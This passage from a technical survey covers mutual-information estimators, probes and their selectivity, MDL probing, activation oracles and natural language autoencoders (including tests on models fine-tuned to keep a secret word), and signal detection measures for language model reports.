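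The comparison included KSG, a related nearest-neighbour method called WKL, InfoNCE, two versions of MINE, and MINDE. MINDE trains a diffusion model to remove noise from data, then calculates the information from how much knowing one variable changes how the model denoises the other. MINDE-C models one variable given the other, while MINDE-J models both jointly. No method performed best in every test.

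| Data | More accurate | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| A few dimensions | Nearest neighbours | Variational estimates level off when the information is high |
| Many dimensions, high information, ample data | MINDE-C | Variational estimates level off far below the true value |
| Image features from a trained network, up to 3.3 bits | KSG (16 dimensions), MINE and InfoNCE | MINDE-J was wrong by 6 to 9 bits in 16 dimensions; both MINDE versions were unstable in 512 |
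| Raw images of digits that share a brightness level, 7.2 bits | MINDE-C, wrong by 1.3 bits | MINE was wrong by 3.3 to 5 bits; nearest neighbours and InfoNCE were too slow |

Reducing the dimensions first made MINE and InfoNCE accurate to within 0.1 bits on the image features, although the variational methods had failed completely on the original colour images. The features probably separated the classes well, so this was an easy test. WKL still failed on the 16-dimensional features, with errors as large as the information itself.

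MINDE avoids the variational methods' ceiling but needs more data and tends to overestimate when it has too little. On the 500-dimensional test, where the true value was 4 bits, Abdelaleem and colleagues got 131 bits from MINDE-C and 412 from MINDE-J. The shape of each variable's distribution also affects the estimate. With 64 dimensions and a true value of 185 bits, MINDE-C recovered about 144 bits from normally distributed variables but only 72 when Foresti and colleagues transformed the same variables to have uniform distributions.

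Some failures come from the data rather than the estimator. For two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits, which rises steeply as $\rho$ approaches 1. At about 9.5 bits, the correlation differs from 1 by only a millionth, which is close to the rounding error of standard 32-bit arithmetic. Rare events can also cause failures because they can carry much of the information but hardly appear in the sample.

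### A protocol for checking an estimate

None of these methods shows by itself when its result is wrong. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore add checks to critic-based estimators:

1. Train the critic on most of the data and compute the information on both the training and the held-out data after each pass. The held-out value rises and then falls as the critic starts to memorise. Stop where it peaks, but report the training value at that point.
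2. Increase the number of dimensions in which the critic summarises source and state until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into $\gamma$ equal parts, for $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, and repeat the estimate on each part.
4. Fit the curve $a_0 + a_1\gamma + a_2\gamma^2$ to the results. If $|a_2/a_1|$ exceeds 0.1, drop the largest $\gamma$ and refit. If the curve is still not nearly straight once only values up to 5 remain, report that the estimation failed.
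5. Otherwise, fit a straight line and extend it to $\gamma = 0$, which corresponds to infinite data. Report that value with its prediction interval, after checking that the points do not lie systematically to one side of the line.

They report the training value because the held-out value is too low on average, even with a nearly perfect critic. However, the training value is not a guaranteed lower bound, because the critic may have fitted chance patterns. A shuffle test therefore has to retrain the critic for each shuffle.

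On the 500-dimensional test, where the true value was 4 bits, the protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from only 256 samples. With 16,384 samples it estimated 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, a range that excludes the true value. Another test used two images of different examples of the same digit, one rotated and scaled and the other covered with noise. The protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was 3.32.

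The checks detect errors that change with the sample size, but they can miss errors caused by a critic that is too simple. In a test on spiral-shaped data with 1.47 bits of information, a small critic estimated 1.00 ± 0.06 bits and passed the straightness test. A critic with wider layers estimated 1.43 ± 0.07 bits. The interval covers only the uncertainty for a given critic, so the experimenter also has to try larger ones.

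The protocol assumes that the dependence between source and state is low-dimensional, even if the state is high-dimensional. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden dimensions instead of 10, the estimator recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden dimensions, it failed. In their simplified model, the number of samples needed just to detect a relation grows with the square of the number of hidden dimensions, divided by the information.

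This assumption is plausible when the source is one of a few cities, since the average states for 50 cities span at most 49 dimensions. It is much less certain for the information between two whole layers, which may share thousands of weakly related features.

### Choosing an estimator

The following procedure combines these results for a network's activations:

1. Specify the source, the state and any bins or noise. If the source is discrete and randomised, start with the Barber-Agakov bound on new trials. Its only ceiling is the entropy of the source, and it needs no model of how the activations are distributed.
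2. If the state has many dimensions, compress it with a method fitted on separate trials, and compare several sizes.
3. For a continuous source and about ten dimensions or fewer, try KSG. For more dimensions, try InfoNCE with enough candidates that $\log_2 K$ is well above the expected information. If the estimate approaches that ceiling, raise $K$ or switch to SMILE with a critic that adds noise to its summaries. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that this version followed a true value of 8 bits, while ordinary SMILE overshot. Consider MINDE only with high information and plenty of data.
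4. Test the chosen method on synthetic data with the planned number of trials and dimensions. For a continuous source, draw pairs of normal variables with a known correlation and pass each side through a fixed random network. Ten pairs with a correlation of 0.65 share about 4 bits, provided the networks lose nothing. Include cases with no information and with more than expected. Plain normal variables are too easy a test.
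5. For a discrete source, also make a test from real activations. Take two equally frequent cities that a probe distinguishes without error, and swap the label in a random 20% of trials. The true information between label and state is then 0.278 bits, as for the lamp and the neuron.
6. Run the method on the real data, with smaller samples and larger critics, and again with shuffled sources. Reject estimates that exceed the entropy of the source or keep changing with the sample size or the critic.
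7. Report the estimate and its interval together with the bins or noise, the compression, the size of the critic and the errors on the synthetic data. If the method missed 4 known bits by one bit, a difference of half a bit between two layers is weak evidence that they differ.

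## Reading the state with probes and with language models

With the Barber-Agakov bound, a probe's predictions give a minimum for the mutual information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work this out for a label $T$ and a state $R$. The experimenter gives the trained probe new trials and averages $\log_2 \frac{1}{q(t|r)}$, where $q(t|r)$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. This average is the held-out cross-entropy, or loss:

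$$H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|r)\,\|\,q(\cdot|r)\big)\big]$$

Here $H(T|R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal reader of the state. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it cannot be negative. The loss is therefore never below $H(T|R)$, which gives

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T|R)$$

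Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the internal states of multilingual BERT. In English, the 16 tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe had a loss of 0.23 bits. The states therefore carried at least 3.38 bits about the tag, or 94% of the maximum.

The bound depends on the probe's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose a probe reads the lamp from the neuron and is right in 80% of trials. If it gives its answer a probability of 0.8 each time, its loss is 0.722 bits and the bound is the full 0.278 bits. If it gives the same answers a probability of 0.99, its loss is 1.34 bits and the bound is −0.34 bits, which is valid but uninformative because information is never negative. It therefore helps to rescale an overconfident probe's probabilities on separate trials before computing the bound.

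### Whether the probe supplies the answer

A good bound shows that a reader can predict the label from the state, but the reader may have contributed much of the answer. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If the state merely identifies the word, a probe can learn that word's usual tag from its training labels, so the grammatical knowledge comes from the probe rather than the network.

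Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. They called the difference the probe's selectivity. They used ELMo, an older language model, and 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word.

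| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that experimenters should prefer selective probes, because their accuracy depends more on the network. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read from it.

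Pimentel and colleagues instead recommended using the best probe available, however large, because a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes remembering facts about individual words. In a control task, the random tag is a function of the word, so a state that identifies the word carries complete information about the tag. On their view, high accuracy on the task is therefore a correct finding about the state.

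*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompted a language model to act as a probe. The model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot encode the answers to a random task.

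Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues used a control function $c$, which strips a state of its context and keeps only the word. The gain is the information that the full state adds:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

For English, BERT's states carried an estimated 0.16 bits more information about the tag than fastText vectors, which represent words without context. The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, although the data processing inequality implies that the true gain cannot be negative. The estimate is a difference between two lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low. In those six languages, the probe on BERT's states must have missed more information about the tag than the probe on the word vectors did.

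Pimentel and colleagues also argued that, as long as different sentences produce different states, BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English rather than about BERT. They concluded that the field should define how easy information is to extract, but they did not offer a definition.

### Counting the cost of learning

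Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by including the effort of learning in the score. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the recorded states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In online coding, they proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and they divide the data into blocks. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%.
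2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Alice and Bob separately train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ costs $\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$ bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label, then add up the bits.

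If the blocks end at trials $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$ and $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ trials, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j|x_j)}$$

where $x_j$ is the state in trial $j$ and $y_j$ its label. Every label after the first block counts as a test before it counts as training data. A probe that finds a general rule early saves bits on all later blocks, while a probe that memorises pays for each new word.

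Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, with about 950,000 words of training text. Layer 0 is ELMo's representation of each word before adding any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
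| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kbits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, presumably because each word has exactly one random tag, but the code still shows that the real tags are easier to learn. Voita and Titov got similar results with a variational code, which explicitly counts the information in the probe's weights. At layer 1, this code took 85 kbits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones.

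Subtracting the code length from the entropy of the labels gives a looser lower bound on mutual information than the fully trained probe does, because the code length includes the extra bits needed to encode labels while the probe is still learning. The code length also depends on the amount of data, since those extra bits make up a smaller share of the total when there are more labels. A comparison between two layers is therefore fair only with the same trials, blocks and type of probe.

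### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues mention one possible exception to the lack of a definition, a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues. Its central idea, usable information, starts from a class of readers $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T|R)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(T|R)$ is the lowest average loss any reader in the class can reach with the state, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest without the state. If the class contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller class, a trained probe again gives a lower bound on usable information, because training may not find the best reader in the class.

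Suppose two units of a network are each on or off at random, and the label is whether they match. Together, the units determine the label, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. No weighted sum of their activities separates the two matching cases from the other two, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer contains a unit that is active only when they match, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

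In these terms, the two sides of the dispute measured different things. The largest probe comes closest to the mutual information, which hardly depends on what the network has learned. A restricted probe measures how explicit the network has made the label. This is usually the more interesting quantity for a network, but it means little unless the report names the class of readers. The class should also suit the question. Linear probes are reasonable for testing what the next layer can easily pick up, while someone checking whether private data could leak should use the strongest reader available.

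### Comparing layers with the output

An experimenter who uses the same class of probe throughout can follow a piece of information from the layers to the output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *What do your logits know?* for three models that take both images and text. They showed each model a computer-generated scene and asked it to say in one word whether the scene contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the scene from the layers, from the final logits, and from a tuned lens, which estimates the final logits from each layer. They kept all versions of an image in the same data split, so a probe could not recognise a test image from training.

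The reported accuracies set a minimum for the information in the state. If a reader picks the correct label in a fraction $a$ of trials, and the $n$ labels are equally frequent, its answers carry at least $\log_2 n - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2(n-1)$ bits, where $h(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. The table applies this bound to the results for Llama-3.2-11B, assuming the eight colours are equally frequent.

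| What the probe reads | Object's colour correct | Minimum information about colour | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 78% | 1.6 bits | 0.73 |
| Tuned-lens logits for "yes" and "no" at all layers (about 80 values) | 66% | 1.1 bits | 1.32 |
| About 80 final logits | 75% | 1.5 bits | 1.18 |
| About 40 final logits | 60% | 0.9 bits | 1.40 |
| 2 final logits ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 0.0 bits | 1.78 |
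| Chance | 12% | 0 bits | 2.00 |

The logits for "yes" and "no" contained almost nothing about the colour, but 80 logits contained nearly as much as the best layer and did better than 80 tuned-lens values. Someone who sees only the logits may therefore be able to read much of what the layers contain. Many commercial interfaces show only the top 20 logits. In a simulation of this restriction, probes still got the colour right in 30% to 36% of cases.

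The colour sometimes appears in the question, so part of this accuracy may come from the text rather than the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated properties that appeared in the question from those that did not. The probes predicted the first group better, but they were also well above chance on the second, which included the number of other objects. The paper's summary overstates the result for the smallest output, which is two logits. It describes the type of noise added to an image as highly predictable from them, but the probes were right in only 37% to 51% of cases, when chance was 33%.

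### Language models as readers

Each probe is trained to read one property, so experimenters have to train another for every new property. A language-model reader instead takes activations from a target model together with any question in ordinary words. The simplest version, Patchscopes, doesn't require training the reader. Researchers copy an activation from the target into a second run of the same model, with a prompt that asks for a description.

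Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned the reader on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions that the target had received, some were yes/no questions about a text, and some required the reader to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the experimenters add the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at that placeholder:

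$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, but it discards any information in the length of $v$.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different design in 2026, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in a short text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training starts with example summaries, then rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The method doesn't need a known correct description for each activation, because it compares the reconstruction with the original activation.

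### Information beyond the input text

A reader can supply information that the target model hasn't computed. This problem is worse with language models than with probes, because language models already have broad knowledge of the world from training. For example, if an activation indicates that the text mentions Japan, a language model can output "yen" even if the target model has computed nothing about currencies.

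Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, using each model as both target and reader. They took questions from six sets used in earlier studies, on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared the answers produced by Patchscopes and by LIT, which fine-tunes the reader and gives it the activations of a whole layer, with the same model's answers from the input text alone.

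| Reader | Llama, average correct | Ministral, average correct |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Same model, with text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average, though LIT did on some sets. With Llama, LIT named the athlete's sport in 84% of cases, compared with 76% for the text-only model. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, and had Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This approach did about as well as LIT, or better, on four of the six sets. A good score on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the input text, but doesn't necessarily show anything more about the target.

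The researchers also fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people that were new to the reader model. When the people's attributes matched what their names suggested, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on every question. The reader's correct answers had apparently been based on the names.

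Those zeros don't prove that the reader ignored available information. The target could answer questions about the people, but the activations the researchers recorded may not have contained the facts. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target's activations was right in only 18% to 38% of cases, so the activations may have held little information for any reader to find.

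For someone who already has the text $S$, a state $R$ adds $I(T;R|S)$ bits about a label $T$. This quantity is zero for every label if a single deterministic network produces every state. A reader with limited computing power might still benefit from the state. But to show that a state contains information that the text lacks, the experimenter has to vary the network while keeping the text the same.

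To create models that keep a secret word, researchers fine-tune copies of one model, training each to hint at a different word without ever saying it. On 20 such copies of Gemma-2-9B, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The prompts did not contain the secret words.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of each of four models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", and gave the versions identical prompts. They applied each original model's released autoencoder to its fine-tuned versions without retraining it. The descriptions contained the version's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the prompt, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The text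 could not have produced this difference, so the descriptions carried information from the fine-tuned weights.

This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results. A model that must keep hinting at one word is likely to process that word in almost any conversation, whereas a fact about an invented person may appear in the activations only when a question calls for it. The secret-word results show that a reader can recover information that isn't in the text, but they don't show that any particular answer relies on such information.

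### Missed and invented content

When a reader fails to mention something, the state may still contain it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word. The oracles became worse at reading that word, although the researchers had expected them to specialize in it. For models that gave hints freely, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the word exactly in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

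A linear probe could still identify which of the five words was involved from the oracle's later layers, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. (Such a probe may partly recognise the fine-tuned model instead of the word, a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva raise about their probes on the target models.) Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word to its answers. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped answer a training question.

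The form of the question also matters. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models with 20 possible secret words, using 6,000 samples for each method. The oracles named the right word in 22% to 43% of cases when they wrote freely, and most wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the oracle gave the 20 candidates, the right word came first in 53% to 65% of cases. No method could exceed 5% without activations. The oracles' choices carried at least 1.3 to 1.9 bits about the secret word, out of a possible 4.3, by the formula used for the colours.

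Scoring the candidates also gave the most informative confidence. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% to 96% of the time. When the oracle instead wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, this fell to 40% to 53%, no better than chance, and one oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. If there is no list of candidates, the experimenter can ask the same question 20 times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence, which reached 72% to 89% on the same measure. With a list, the oracle acts as an ordinary probe, and the experimenter can use its probabilities to compute the bound on mutual information.

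Free descriptions also include claims that have no basis in the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the descriptions from four released autoencoders into separate claims and check each one against the source. The source contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. One text gave a performer's stage name and real name. Its description correctly indicated that the passage was about a real name, but gave several wrong ones.

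Despite the high rate of confabulation, the descriptions were informative. A judge given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. Some unsupported claims could also be accurate reports of what the target predicted would come next, since the check covered only the text so far. However, individual names and details in the descriptions are not reliable.

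When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. The reward explains part of this, because it pays for any wording that helps the second model rebuild the activation, whether or not the wording is true. It also has a blind spot. If activations and reconstructions all have length 1, the lowest possible average error for a description $z$ is

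$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[H\,|\,z] \rVert$$

where $H$ is the activation. Only the average of the activations that fit the description matters. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions and so provides 1 bit. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the error stays at 2 and the description earns no reward.

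Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the second model the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards descriptions that help the model remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" shows that the original was "right". The reward, summed over many noise levels, is derived from a bound on the probability of the activation given the description, so it depends on whether the description includes the missing bit. With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported claims was 72% instead of 84% for Qwen, 61% instead of 78% for Gemma, and 73% instead of 81% for Apertus. The judge's accuracy in classifying the source texts changed by less than one point. Most claims were still unsupported, which is unsurprising because this reward doesn't check them against the text either.

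### Baselines to run

An input-only baseline gives the same reader the text and the question but no activations. For a probe, the equivalent baseline replaces each state with a vector that identifies only the word or the prompt. The versions with and without activations need the same answer format. Li and colleagues accepted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which put wordy text-only answers at a disadvantage.

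Voita and Titov point out that probe accuracy may hardly differ between a trained network and one with random weights, so it is better to compare description lengths for this baseline. The experimenter has to train a new reader for the random network. An oracle trained on the real network would probably fail on the random one whatever the random network's states contained, so its failure would not show that those states lack the information.

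Scrambling the labels across trials and retraining the probe should bring its bound to zero or below. If the bound stays positive, something connects the training and test trials, such as the same text appearing in both. Hewitt and Liang's random tags instead measure how much the probe can memorise, because each word keeps the same tag wherever it appears. For an oracle that needs no training on the labels, the experimenter can score its existing answers against the labels of other trials to see how often it would be right by giving common answers such as "dollar".

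Finally, the experimenter can keep the question and substitute another input's activations. If the answer still fits the original input, it came from the question or the reader's own knowledge, whereas an answer that fits the substitute came from the activations. The two inputs should be as similar as possible. Lek and colleagues pair sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and compare the probability that a judge assigns to the right answer when given each description. A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero, because it fits both sentences equally well.

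## Separating sensitivity from bias in reports

An experimenter can ask a system whether a signal was present instead of reading its state from outside. The system's answer depends on both its sensitivity and its criterion. Using signal detection theory, the experimenter can measure the two separately from the hit rate (how often the system says yes when the signal is present) and the false-alarm rate (how often it says yes when the signal is absent).

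### From two rates to sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each trial gives the observer a single amount of evidence, and that the observer says yes if this amount exceeds a criterion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives as examples of evidence the loudness of a sound, the familiarity of a word and the apparent guilt of a defendant. For a language model, the evidence can be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", which an experimenter can record directly.

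The evidence varies from trial to trial, so it has one distribution for trials with the signal and another for trials without it. Suppose both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are $d'$ apart. If we put zero halfway between the means, they lie at $d'/2$ and $-d'/2$. The hit rate $H$ (not to be confused with entropy) is the share of the signal distribution above the criterion $c$, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of the no-signal distribution above it:

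$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the equations in this form to predict people's answers in a memory test. To work backwards from observed rates, we apply the inverse of $\Phi$, written $z$, which gives $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $d'$, and adding them leaves $-2c$:

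$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

A $d'$ of zero means the distributions coincide. A negative $c$ means the observer leans towards answering yes (a liberal criterion), and a positive $c$ means it leans towards answering no (a conservative one).

Suppose an observer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Then $z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $z(0.3) = -0.52$, so its sensitivity, $d'$, is 1.37 and its criterion, $c$, is −0.16. If the observer becomes more cautious and raises its criterion by one standard deviation, to 0.84, the hit rate falls to 44% and the false-alarm rate to 6%. Its $d'$ is still 1.37, but someone who looked only at the hit rate would conclude that it had become much worse at detecting the signal.

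| Criterion $c$ | Hits | False alarms | Correct | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.16 | 80% | 30% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.84 | 44% | 6% | 69% | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 9% | 0.4% | 55% | 0.04 bits |

The value of $c$ gives the position of the criterion relative to the evidence, so it cannot distinguish a lower threshold from internal activity that adds the same amount of evidence on every trial. This ambiguity matters when the system's own activity affects its reports. In people, *Mistaking imagination for reality* found that imagining the thing to be detected made observers more willing to report that it was present, and *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* links such biases to brain activity before the stimulus appeared. Concept injection could likewise make a language model more likely to say yes to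 any question.

### Why the information in an answer depends on bias

With 80% hits and 30% false alarms, the observer says yes in 55% of trials, so the entropy of its answers is 0.993 bits. Once we know whether the signal was present, the entropy is 0.722 bits on trials with the signal and 0.881 bits on trials without it, for an average of 0.802 bits. The difference is 0.191 bits. For the cautious observer, the same calculation gives 0.812 − 0.666 = 0.147 bits.

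The information falls because a yes-or-no answer sorts graded evidence into two categories, and an extreme criterion puts nearly every trial into the same one. In this example, the evidence carries about 0.27 bits wherever the criterion lies. Even the best criterion preserves only 0.19 bits, because the answer doesn't indicate how far the evidence was from the criterion.

Two systems with equally good evidence can transmit different amounts of information if they use different thresholds. *Applications of information theory in plant disease management* (2008) illustrates this with a risk score that predicts stem rot in oilseed rape. Among the thresholds it compares, 35 gives the most information about the disease and 50 gives the least.

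*Using Information Theory to Measure Psychophysical Performance* (2021) converts $d'$ into bits with the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + d'^2)$. This assumes that the signal is normally distributed, with a variance $d'^2$ times that of the noise, so it does not hold for a signal that is either present or absent. The formula gives 0.76 bits in the example, and for any $d'$ above 1.73 it gives more than 1 bit, which is impossible for a signal with two values. If the two values are equally frequent and $d'$ apart, their variance is $d'^2/4$. Using that variance in the formula gives an upper bound of 0.28 bits, close to the true 0.27.

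### ROC curves and forced choice

An experimenter can measure sensitivity without depending on one criterion by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the four rows of the table are points on one such curve. Human observers usually supply the points by rating their confidence. A scale with six ratings gives five points, because the experimenter can draw the line between yes and no at five places. With a language model, the experimenter can record the logit difference and move the threshold afterwards.

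The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial has more evidence than a randomly chosen trial without the signal. It is 0.5 if the evidence is useless and 1 if it separates the trials perfectly. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but if they are normal with equal variances, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$$

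A $d'$ of 1.37 gives an AUC of 0.83.

The AUC is also the share of correct answers in a two-alternative forced choice, where the observer receives one signal and one non-signal and picks which is the signal. The observer can choose the option with more evidence of a signal, so it doesn't need a criterion for saying yes. The observer in the example would be right 83% of the time in this task, compared with 75% when it answered yes or no, although its sensitivity is the same. A preference for the first option could still distort the result, so the experimenter should randomise the order.

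### Extreme rates and unequal variances

If an observer never misses or never gives a false alarm, $z$ is infinite for that rate and $d'$ has no finite value. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* applies it to all its data. With 50 hits in 50 signal trials and 5 false alarms in 50 others, the corrected rates are 50.5/51 and 5.5/51, and $d'$ is 3.57. With ten times as many trials and the same raw rates, $d'$ is 4.37, so a very high $d'$ partly reflects the number of trials. If the observer in either example always said yes, both corrected rates would be equal and $d'$ would be zero, whatever the quality of its evidence.

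The formula for $d'$ also assumes that the evidence varies equally on trials with and without the signal. Suppose the evidence has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without the signal, and mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5 with it. The formula gives a $d'$ of 1.17 with a threshold at 0.5 and 1.67 with a threshold at 2, so a more cautious observer appears more sensitive even though the evidence is the same.

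Plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ for several thresholds reveals the problem. The points lie on a line with slope $s = \sigma_{\text{noise}}/\sigma_{\text{signal}}$, which is 1 for equal variances and 0.67 here. The corrected measure

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big(z(H) - s\,z(F)\big)$$

is 1.18 at both thresholds. A single pair of rates cannot reveal the slope, so the experimenter needs ratings or a graded record of the evidence.

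*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models meet the equal-variance assumption. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. A model divides its logits by the temperature before choosing a token, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Correct answers counted as signal trials and wrong answers as noise, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. The zROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1 it ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in human recognition memory. The models' confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones, so $d'$ from a single threshold would have been misleading.

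Changing the payoffs in an experiment with people moves their criterion but leaves their sensitivity unchanged. Cacioli also tested whether changing a model's temperature has the same effect, and found that it does not. On one question set, raising the temperature of the base version of Llama 3 from 0.1 to 2.0 moved its criterion from −2.51 to −1.43, but also raised its AUC from 0.75 to 0.86. Its share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%, so the higher AUC does not mean the model had more information. Temperature changes which answers the model produces, and so which trials count as signal and noise. At high temperatures, many wrong answers probably contain improbable words, which makes them easy to tell from correct ones.

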